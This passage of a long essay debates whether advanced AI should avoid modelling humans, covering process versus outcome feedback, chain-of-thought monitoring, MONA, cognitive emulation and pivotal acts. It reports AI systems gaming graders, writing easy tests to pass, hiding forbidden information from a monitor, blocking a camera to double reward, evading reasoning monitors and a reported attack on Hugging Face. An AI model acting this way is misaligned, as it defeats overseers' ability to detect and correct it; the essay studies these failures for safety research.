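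Shah concludes that the most useful systems will collect the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. Such a system understands people very well, even if its human model is only implicit, so it brings back the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. A system with fewer bits avoids some of the danger but can never be as useful. Shah compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he thought probably ran on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

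Shah judges safety methods in the same way. A preference for low-impact plans supplies a few bits, but he fears that a system will treat a strong impact penalty as if it supplied all the bits needed, and so do nothing. The robot that finds Alice's vase intact gets more bits, because it can learn which changes she would like as well as which she would not. He thinks impact measures and safe interruptibility seem to need no human model only because their supporters argue that they are safe, not that they are useful. Tools with formal specifications may be an exception, but he expects a limit on how useful they can be.

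The example exaggerates the loss if people are less particular than it assumes. If the city would accept 64 of the 256 networks, only 2 bits are missing and a random choice succeeds one time in four. The calculation also gives only an upper limit on performance, which a system may not reach. A system can store all 20 bits internally and still act on something else, as the reporter in the vault example might.

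### When a short specification is enough

Shah's argument is weakest in the step from information about what people want to an understanding of people. Suppose a system can answer with any whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, and its developers ask for the square root of 998,001. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible answers, 999, is right, so by typing a number the developers have given the system 20 bits of information about what they want. The system needs arithmetic to answer, but it learns nothing from the request about what its developers approve of or overlook.

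Theorem proving can work the same way. A person writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each step of a proposed proof follows. The search for a proof may be enormous, but the extra information it needs is about mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had studied since Paul Erdős posed it in 1946. The problem can be stated in one sentence: given n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

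Most useful tasks fall somewhere between computing a square root and designing a transit network in how much they depend on human preferences. For the transit network, the city could write a hundred-page brief about noise, fares and protected buildings. This would give a system a lot of information about residents' preferences, but not about which flaws an auditor tends to miss. Shah's step from information about preferences to a human model becomes more convincing as the brief gets longer, because a capable system could work out from it how its writers think. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that avoiding human models reduces usefulness than to the claim that every useful system must have a dangerous human model.

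### Turning a wish into an exact task

Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of the point about usefulness. Even if someone solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing without any human model, they write, it is not obvious how people would use this to bring about a good future. Giving everyone access to a very powerful system that does not encode their values would not ensure that those values shape what happens.

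Someone would first have to turn people's wishes into exact tasks. Developers increasingly prefer to leave this to the machine, but the machine then has to predict what each person meant. Kumar and Garrabrant say it is hard to see how to automate this without modelling humans. If people do it by hand, the speed of the whole process depends on how fast they can write specifications.

In 2021 Garrabrant tried to think of examples. He found it plausible that someone could turn the design of a quantum computer into mathematical questions, or score a system's proposals with a good physics simulation. But he called this "super hard" and did not know how to get from there to a reliable brain scanner. Donald Hobson, from the audience, suggested asking a system to extract as much information as possible from a lump of biochemicals. He immediately added that he did not mean thermal noise, the random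 motion of the molecules. A system that took his first request literally could have spent all its effort recording that motion.

Even a mathematical question may have to be made more precise before an AI system can start on it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for an answer, divides the question into four exact statements. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI's result covers the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and that the two without such a force remain open. Someone who asked only whether the equations can break down would first have had to choose among these four statements.

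*The Positive Defect Problem* also proposes a route to answering the remaining question and proves each of its implications in Lean. But its Lean library contains only theorems about sequences and functions of time, and doesn't formalize a fluid or the Navier–Stokes equation. The paper connects the theorems to fluids through assumptions taken from earlier work. A proof checker can confirm that the theorems follow from those assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether the assumptions describe a fluid.

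OpenAI released a Lean version of its own proof too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's paper and finds that the two do not match. For instance, one lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. The Lean code shows that the main theorem is true, but it does not show that the paper's argument for it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

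In a smaller example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

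Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The proof covers all possible texts, so we can infer little from it about how often a translator would fail on ordinary ones. Resolving an ambiguity also means working out what the writer meant, which is a more practical problem for a developer who wants to avoid human models. A system that resolves ambiguities well needs at least a modest human model, even if the text is about fluids.

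The Navier–Stokes proof also lacked clarity for human readers, which nobody had put into the formal statement as a requirement. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". Researchers had hoped that an answer would give them new tools for understanding turbulence, which requires a proof they can follow. The unstated requirement is an example of missing bits in Shah's sense, and it concerns human readers.

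But the model that wrote the paper had learned from vast amounts of human writing, including readable papers. It had a human model and still failed to give mathematicians what they wanted. A system without one would probably have done no better, so developers would lose less by avoiding human models than a comparison with an ideal assistant suggests.

### People as a source of skill

Human models may also help with tasks that have nothing to do with people. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that developers may want to copy parts of human thinking because they work well, and that these parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. For instance, someone who learns mathematics from textbooks also learns which problems mathematicians find interesting.

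Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about how much this matters. Shah took AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as proof that a system can do some superhuman science without modelling people. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human models, because it would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution, when it could learn this much more easily from humans. Each bit of good decision-making that developers supply would speed up the search, and iterated amplification supplies many.

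Garrabrant replied that developers could supply general principles of good decision-making themselves. He did not find it obvious that a system would learn much more from how people actually decide than from how they think an ideal reasoner would decide. He also accepted that reasoning learned without people might be harder to understand, which would reduce safety as well as performance.

Hubinger had already given a practical reason to expect training on human data to outcompete the alternatives. A system that learns by trial and error needs an environment to act in, and simulating a complex environment takes a lot of resources, particularly if the system has to interact with the real world. Training on text avoids this. A system that needs to pursue goals might learn how by imitating people, who can already do it. In 2020 he thought imitating human language would probably be competitive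 for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

### The record with and without human text

Go provides the cleanest comparison. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat a network of the same design that had learned from experts, so learning from people was a handicap in that game.

This was possible because a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly, and every game has a winner, so even two random players produce results to learn from. A computer can check a formal proof just as exactly, but random symbols almost never form a proof of an interesting theorem. A system that starts from nothing would get hardly any feedback until it had easier problems to practise on, and something would have to choose them.

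AlphaFold avoided this difficulty because it could learn from the protein shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. It learned to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. No one had to describe what makes a prediction good, because the developers could compare it with the measured shape. AlphaFold's training data slightly reflect human interests, since people chose which proteins to measure, but this would not help it persuade an auditor. The method suits problems with an exact score and plenty of measurements, but it does not produce a system that can decide what to measure next.

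More recent attempts to do without human examples often start with a model that has already learned from people. In Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, a language model invents coding problems and tries to solve them, while a program runs the code and checks the answers. This stage needs no problems written by people, but the model was first trained on human text, so the method shows how far self-generated practice can take a system that already has a human model.

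Models trained on human text have made rapid progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims ten results that each resolve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress on one. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Academic mathematicians told NPR that AI had suddenly entered their field within six months, and that large language models seem able to produce real results for the first time.

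Outsiders can check some of these results more fully than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes OpenAI's largest claims from the autumn.

| Announced in 2026 | OpenAI's claim | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | A Lean proof, and a paper that does not match it |
| 26 October | The Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, holds in every dimension | The AI's output, which experts are beginning to study |
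| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, is false | The AI's output, which experts are beginning to study |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists mathematically | Nothing yet, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof |

A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the Yang–Mills proof is correct before releasing it. Their position is similar to the transit audit, because the system that wrote the proof has learned from a great deal of text how people judge an argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Lean would provide a more independent check if someone had stated the theorem correctly.

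These results weaken the hope of automating science without human text. Mathematics should be one of the most favourable subjects for a system that knows nothing about people, since its problems can often be stated briefly, a program can check the answers, and no laboratory work is needed. If models trained on human text lead even in mathematics, they are likely to have a larger advantage in subjects with vaguer tasks. Shah's expectation that learning from people would be the easier route looks right so far.

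The evidence is weaker on whether the other route, training systems from scratch for science, could work. Unlike the experiment with Go, these results do not compare two similar systems that differ only in whether they learned from human text. AI companies also want models that can write emails as well as proofs, so they have spent much more on general models than on systems trained from scratch. That spending may partly explain the general models' lead.

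It is also unclear from the results which human text mattered. A model that proves theorems presumably benefits from mathematics papers and libraries of formal proofs. People wrote these, but they contain little about what people want or overlook. Novels, arguments on social media and customer reviews may help much less. Developers could train a system only on technical writing, as with the equation solver that learned from textbook problems. When researchers filtered biology out of a model's training data, its scores on unrelated subjects barely fell, which is somewhat encouraging. But a model trained on less varied text might lose some general reasoning skill, and no result described here measures how much.

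### Many narrow services

Developers could also split a job, giving the parts that need knowledge of people to one system and the rest to others. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a limited task. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own.

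Drexler's main example is translation. A translator takes in a text, produces a translation and is then finished. It benefits from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because texts cover all of these, but training for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge entirely to translating. Drexler therefore limits the task instead of the knowledge. This preserves most of the usefulness that Shah expects developers to lose. However, a good translator has an extensive human model, so the design does not meet Kumar and Garrabrant's condition.

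One component, a disapproval model, would predict what people approve of, object to or disagree about. Drexler suggests training it on news, history, fiction, law and advice columns, and adding examples from members of the public who try to find its mistakes. Other services would use its predictions as common-sense constraints. In the transit project, one service might design tunnels from data about soil and steel, and another might estimate passenger numbers. The disapproval model would predict that residents are likely to object to a station that replaces the market. Its predictions would supply many of the 8 missing bits, and the tunnel-design service could still have almost no information about people.

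The protection depends on how the services are connected. If the disapproval model only flags problems in a finished plan, the designer has little chance to learn the model's weaknesses. But if developers train the designer to avoid being flagged, the model stops being an independent check, as the filter did in the ticket-booking experiment.

Drexler also argues that a system can give excellent advice without trying to get people to accept it. For example, a planning service rewarded for how well a city's transport works ten years later would have an incentive to talk the council into its preferred plan. A service rewarded for accurately forecasting what each plan would cost and achieve if the council chose it would have no such incentive, because persuading the council would not make the forecasts more accurate. Drexler warns, however, that competition may still favour systems whose advice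 is appealing for the wrong reasons.

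## Is it safer to oversee a system's reasoning or to keep it ignorant of people?

Drexler's forecasting service is rewarded for accurate forecasts, however it arrives at them. Developers could also reward it for reasoning in ways they approve of. This might help them notice a bad method before it did any harm, but it would also teach the service what they approve of. Garrabrant and Shah spent much of their 2021 conversation on this trade-off.

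### Why feedback on reasoning reveals the overseer

Suppose a system solves 1,000 equations and a careful person marks each answer right or wrong. Anyone who can do the mathematics could predict every mark without knowing who gave it, so the marks reveal almost nothing about the marker. Now suppose the person reads 1,000 correct derivations and approves the half that seem best reasoned. These verdicts depend on the marker's preferences, because one marker may like short derivations and another may want every step checked. Each verdict can carry up to one bit of information about the marker, and a system trained on the verdicts will learn some of it.

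Shah said he had not appreciated this point before the conversation. In his invented figures, process feedback increases a system's information about people tenfold for physics and by 1% for sales or marketing. These are proportions, so the marketing system could still gain more in absolute terms. If outcome feedback alone gave a physics system 100 bits about people and a marketing system a million, process feedback would add 900 bits to the first and 10,000 to the second. The marketing system would still know far more about people, which fits Shah's view that the task matters most.

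Garrabrant agreed that process feedback would barely change the total for marketing, but felt it might still bring the system closer to manipulation. He did not explain why. One possible reason is that the task teaches a marketing system about customers, while process feedback teaches it about the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Developers can leave process feedback out. Shah pointed out that the people in iterated amplification could write down only their results, or a program could score the results. But he and Garrabrant thought this would defeat the purpose. Debate, for example, would become an ordinary two-player game like AlphaZero's chess. Training would then favour any reasoning that leads to good results, including reasoning that nobody can follow.

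Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*). Their confusion did no harm, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a score only approximates what people want, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the score, and overseers may not be able to tell which.

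### Two different risks

Garrabrant described a risk with each approach. A system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to discover it through something like evolution, and may end up thinking in an alien way. Learning from people, however, requires the system to model them, which makes it harder for overseers to notice manipulation.

He first suggested that the second risk might be greater, but later withdrew this and said only that the two risks differ in kind. He then argued for working on systems without human models because he was dissatisfied with every known plan. When a plan's risks are poorly understood, research may show that they are lower than they look. This is a good reason to study such systems, but not to build a powerful one before the research is done.

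Shah preferred to improve a plan that he thought would probably work. After considering how anyone would use the systems, he guessed that amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as Garrabrant's approach. The conversation made him slightly more interested in that approach, because process feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but he still would not have put resources into it.

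A single system can also carry both risks. If developers train a model on human text and then reward only its results, the model knows a lot about people and nobody has guided its reasoning. Companies now train many of their math and programming models in roughly this way.

### Would aliens do as well?

Garrabrant proposed a test of whether amplification depends on human models. He thought amplification should solve physics problems as well, or almost as well, if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the people in it. The overseers break hard questions into parts, and aliens could presumably do that too.

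Donald Hobson objected that aliens would not understand English. He also thought that human overseers supply values too obvious to mention, such as not destroying the world when asked to put two strawberries on a plate. Garrabrant replied that the overseers supply only the basics, and the people who choose the questions and use the answers supply the rest. For a social problem, he imagined aliens breaking up the question and consulting humans only about facts of social life. He added that he might be wrong about all this.

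Developers could run a weak version of the test by having two groups of people with very different habits oversee the same physics project. If the results were equally good, the overseers' habits probably contributed little to the system's ability, though the system might still have learned them. A system overseen by aliens would likewise pick up information about aliens, and might learn which arguments they fail to check. A system that passes the test therefore doesn't need human overseers in particular, but it may still know about the overseers it has.

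### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried training with almost nothing but outcome feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded attempts that had the right answer and kept the reasoning separate from it. Training then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

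A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Attempts with a positive A became more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and the 4 with the right answer get one extra point. Each correct attempt then has an A of about 1.73, whether it came from a careful derivation or a lucky guess, and each wrong one has an A of about −0.58.

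During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps without being shown how. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, so readable reasoning need not reduce performance much, although R1 had also received other training that R1-Zero had not.

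R1-Zero's reasoning is only mildly alien, since someone who reads both English and Chinese could probably follow much of it. The model had also learned a lot about people, because DeepSeek built it on a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek believes this text had already taught the base model to produce plausible solutions for the later training to select. The experiment therefore removed most human feedback but left human knowledge in place. Nothing would lead a system that had never seen human text to write its reasoning in English or Chinese.

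Readable reasoning can also have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies models trained on a range of tasks, with and without written reasoning. It concludes that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that a reader can verify the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to game its grader, and this might spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, and a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 examples of such cheating. Neither gave any misaligned answers in their main evaluation. The "toxic persona" feature became more active in GPT-4o, so the cheating may have changed the model in ways the evaluation didn't detect. However, GPT-4o learned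 to cheat by imitating examples, so this result isn't evidence about outcome rewards themselves.

### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, even if they reward only its results. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend using a monitor, an automated system that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour, as one safeguard among several. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, and include Shah as a senior author.

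A model's written reasoning may be revealing for two reasons. First, the model may need to write it. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, so any longer chain of reasoning has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. People can usually understand this text because the models learned to use language from human writing.

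A monitor of this kind can provide the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. If training never rewards the reasoning for looking good, the model is under less pressure to make it look good. Process feedback, which rewards a model for reasoning in an approved way, weakens this protection. Korbak and colleagues warn that it may make the written reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, though they think some forms of it might also make models reason more safely.

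Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. Human raters may see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings of the answer. Developers may use a monitor to find tasks in which models cheat, fix those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't trigger the monitor, an example of the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant described in 2019.

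In 2021 Garrabrant and Shah treated overseeing a system's reasoning and giving feedback on it as much the same thing. Korbak and colleagues give developers a reason to separate the two. But reading a system's reasoning without rewarding it works only while the reasoning stays readable, and they expect that much more training on outcomes could erode habits that models learned from people. This monitoring also requires a system that has learned human language, so developers who keep a system ignorant of people would have to find a substitute or go without.

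It may be possible to reward reasoning for being informative instead of for looking good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. On three sets of safety questions, monitors that read the partly finished reasoning became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. A probe of the model's internal activations also improved. The model is small by current standards, so this is only an early sign that training can preserve readable reasoning.

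The trend in the most capable models is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and Astra appeared better aligned than Sol in its other tests. Those tests matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative, and OpenAI wants to develop audits that don't depend on that reasoning.

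Changes in model design could make monitoring even harder. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Astra passes information through part of its network several times before writing anything. This saves computing power but weakens the argument from necessity, because the model can do more of its reasoning without text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

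Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

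### Rewarding only plans that people can follow

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, keeps some process feedback and drops most of the pressure from results. Shah is again a senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

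ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose a system designs a survey of passengers and then designs a transit network for the people surveyed. A program scores the network by how well it serves those people. The system can easily get a high score by surveying only at quiet hours, because the survey then leaves out the crowds.

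| Survey | Overseer's approval of the survey | Later score for the network | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All day | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Quiet hours only | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Ordinary training with both rewards favours the quiet-hours survey because its total reward is higher. MONA trains the first step on approval alone, so it favours the all-day survey. The overseer only has to think the all-day survey is more useful, and doesn't have to recognise the trick.

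Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then wrote poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with separate tests.

In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model triggered almost no penalties but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application,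 the model's performance fell sharply, so it must have been passing the nationality on in some hidden form. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model could without knowing the nationality.

Garrabrant used a similar example in 2021. Developers can train a credit-scoring system until a second network can no longer detect an applicant's race from the system's internal values, and he wanted a much better version of this technique for thoughts about people. The loan experiment is a warning for such plans, because a system that benefits from forbidden information may learn to hide it from the detector. But the monitor was not the only cause of the hiding in that experiment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information, probably because earlier training had taught it to avoid the subject.

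The third setting was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks for twice the reward, but the agent trained with MONA did not. The agents that blocked the camera had no information about people, so this ignorance did not prevent them from tampering with the equipment meant to monitor them.

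MONA reduces performance, because a system trained this way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, whose failures developers can usually still detect and fix.

MONA also depends on the overseer's judgement. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to achieve, the hidden use of nationality came back. Approval therefore has to reflect what the overseer expects, which gives the system information about the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to convince a rater that an action will turn out well, and that the method can't prevent flattery within a single answer. MONA reduces the chance of plans that nobody understands, but developers need other protection against the manipulation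 that worries Garrabrant.

### Making systems think as people do

The opposite of keeping a system ignorant of people is to have it reason like a person. *Cognitive Emulation*, published in 2023 by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wants to reproduce the steps of human thought in components that developers understand, without copying the brain cell by cell, and to keep track of any part whose workings developers can't explain.

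Conjecture relies on specifically human limits for safety. It hopes that such systems would have roughly human abilities and fail in familiar ways, because laws and workplaces have long experience with human failures and very little with the failures of an alien intelligence. As a test, developers should be able to replace the people in any organisation with these systems without greatly changing how the organisation behaves. Garrabrant's test instead replaces people with aliens, on the theory that solving physics problems requires nothing specifically human.

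A system of this kind would contain an extensive human model under Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, which covers imitations of human thought. Conjecture expects that developers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. Even so, the system could presumably deceive an inspector about as well as a capable person could. Under the proposal, developers would accept this risk to avoid reasoning that nobody understands.

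Conjecture's design also requires more than DeepSeek did when it taught R1 to write in a conversational style. R1 may produce human-looking text through calculations that don't resemble human reasoning. Conjecture's system would have to follow human reasoning in the calculations themselves, and developers would have to understand them well enough to set limits on what the system can do.

The proposal doesn't explain how to achieve this. Conjecture said it was withholding most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Readers complained they could not judge whether the plan would work, and one asked for a concrete line of research. Another questioned whether people know how to build safe institutions out of humans, given how recklessly some AI companies behave.

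Several readers also doubted that such systems could keep up with ordinary ones. Conjecture concedes that its approach is slower and compares it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed far more specialised human work than AlphaZero and played much worse.

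## Could such systems matter if others build AI that models people?

Building one system carefully does not protect people from a system that another company builds carelessly, so Garrabrant needed to argue for more than safety. In 2021 he proposed that developers can make a very capable system that only does science, that this system would be safer than one that models people, and that it would be enough to avert a catastrophe from AI. He gave the last claim only a "small but non-negligible probability", but he thought all three were likely enough to be true together that the idea deserved a lot of attention.

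All three claims have to be true for the plan to work. Suppose the first has a 50% chance of being true, the second has a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third has a 20% chance if both are. The plan then has a 5% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

Shah was more pessimistic about each claim, though "not by much". He and Garrabrant disagreed more about how likely the usual methods were to fail. Suppose the plan would avert a catastrophe in 5% of the cases where those methods fail. Someone who expects them to fail 10% of the time would see the risk fall from 10% to 9.5%. Someone who expects them to fail 90% of the time would see it fall from 90% to 85.5%, a reduction nine times as large. Shah was closer to the first position and Garrabrant to the second.

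Garrabrant also suggested that AI would have modelled people less if nobody had worried about safety. Shah replied that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Companies later used human feedback to train assistants, which fits Shah's view, although safety researchers such as Christiano had helped develop the method. Either way, a developer who avoids human models now competes with developers who use them.

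### Coordination or a decisive lead

In his 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah argued that their research would matter only if nobody built the most useful AI systems before solving the problems with human models. He saw two ways this could happen. Developers around the world could coordinate, or one developer could get far enough ahead to perform a pivotal act, a single use of AI that removes the danger from other, unsafe projects. The second route usually assumes a sudden jump in what AI can do.

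After a pivotal act, the leading developer could take its time over safety, so research done today would add little. Shah concluded that the research must help before the act, by making safe the system that assists with the act. But that system could not predict how society would respond, because such predictions require a human model.

Suppose a developer's system invents a very cheap source of energy, and the developer offers the design to governments that shut down dangerous AI projects. The system can't predict whether a rival government will accept the offer, steal the design or bomb the factory. People would have to work out everything except the technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he had little more than intuition to go on. The developer could ask an ordinary AI assistant about the politics, but would then depend on AI that models people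 for the riskiest part of the plan.

Shah's two conditions apply less well to safety methods that need no human model, such as impact measures and containment. Developers could add these to a system that does model people, without waiting for their competitors. One reader of the 2019 post imagined three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of preventing disaster in an accident. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

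1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

or about 94%. If they always fail together, it is only 60%. An impact measure seems unlikely to fail for the same reason as a system that misreads people's preferences, so it could be a valuable second defence. The calculation is too hopeful if the system can talk its operators into switching off the penalty and opening the container.

### Brain scanning and other routes

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher in the audience, doubted that an AI unable to deal with people could compete with other systems or help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He asked for a plausible story in which such an AI helped. The most concrete possibility discussed was brain scanning.

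Garrabrant imagined a science system that invents a way to scan brains and build far larger computers. People could then run HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a structure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on. Iterated amplification trains a network to approximate HCH. Garrabrant thought running HCH itself would be a lot safer, and that people lack only the technology and computing power to do it. One version of his plan turns Jupiter into a supercomputer. He called that version "silly" and offered it only as a proof of concept.

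Donald Hobson asked why anyone would bother with the structure. Copies of AI safety researchers could live in a virtual village and work for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside. They would have to think roughly ten million times as fast as ordinary people.

This route starts without human models but ends with the most detailed ones possible. It presumably appeals because a faithful copy of a person would keep that person's values, which a model trained on ratings might miss. But mistreating the copies could be mind crime on a huge scale. Others in the audience doubted that the values would survive. Joe Collman thought the copies might do what they considered best for the world instead of answering the question, and Hobson worried that in a very large HCH, the ideas that spread best would crowd out the good ones. Garrabrant answered that he would want people who follow strict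 procedures.

The participants also discussed a more direct use of technology. Ben Pace, who was reading out the audience's questions, thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained great influence over the world. Shah doubted this unless the inventor already led a major power, and Hobson could not see how to do it without massive collateral damage. Collman objected that even a successful takeover would leave the AI problem unsolved, because people in the world the winner controlled could still build unsafe AI.

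A lead is therefore useful mainly because it gives the leader time. The leader would still have to stop other projects and then solve the problem that the science system avoided. Shah would bet that scientific knowledge alone is not enough to take control, but perhaps not with 99% confidence.

### Whose values would guide the tool?

A system with no values of its own serves whoever chooses its tasks. If someone asks for a molecule that blocks a particular protein, the answer could be a medicine or a nerve agent, and a system without a model of people can't tell which. An assistant with such a model might recognise the danger and refuse. Developers of a system without one would need someone else to check each request.

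Garrabrant expected the people who use such a system to supply the values, so it matters who they are, especially if a few of them have a decisive lead. *Thoughts on Human Models* connects this to what the researcher Wei Dai calls the human safety problem, which is that people's own judgement may fail when new powers put them in situations unlike any they have faced. A company that had only sold software might suddenly have to decide which countries get cheap energy. The design of its system would not ensure that the company decided well or shared the decision with anyone else.

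### No help with alignment research

Hubinger raised a different objection to STEM AI in 2020. The system's safety depends on it not thinking about humans, so it can't safely work out how to align other AI systems with them. Of the eleven proposals in his overview, he considered STEM AI the only one that could not be used for alignment work.

Hubinger feared that STEM AI would speed up dangerous technology without speeding up safety. If it designed computer chips that cost a tenth as much, AI companies could afford to train much larger models without knowing any more about how to make them safe. Developers could concentrate on technologies that might help with alignment, such as copying whole brains, though he found it quite unclear whether this would work. He also thought new technology could give its owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

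Recent experiments give some idea of what developers would forgo. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to correct faults in small language models. They studied ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw how it scored on several tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

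(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced progress across them. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 combine to √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and a method that fails to improve results on one of the tests scores 0.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test they had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the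 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

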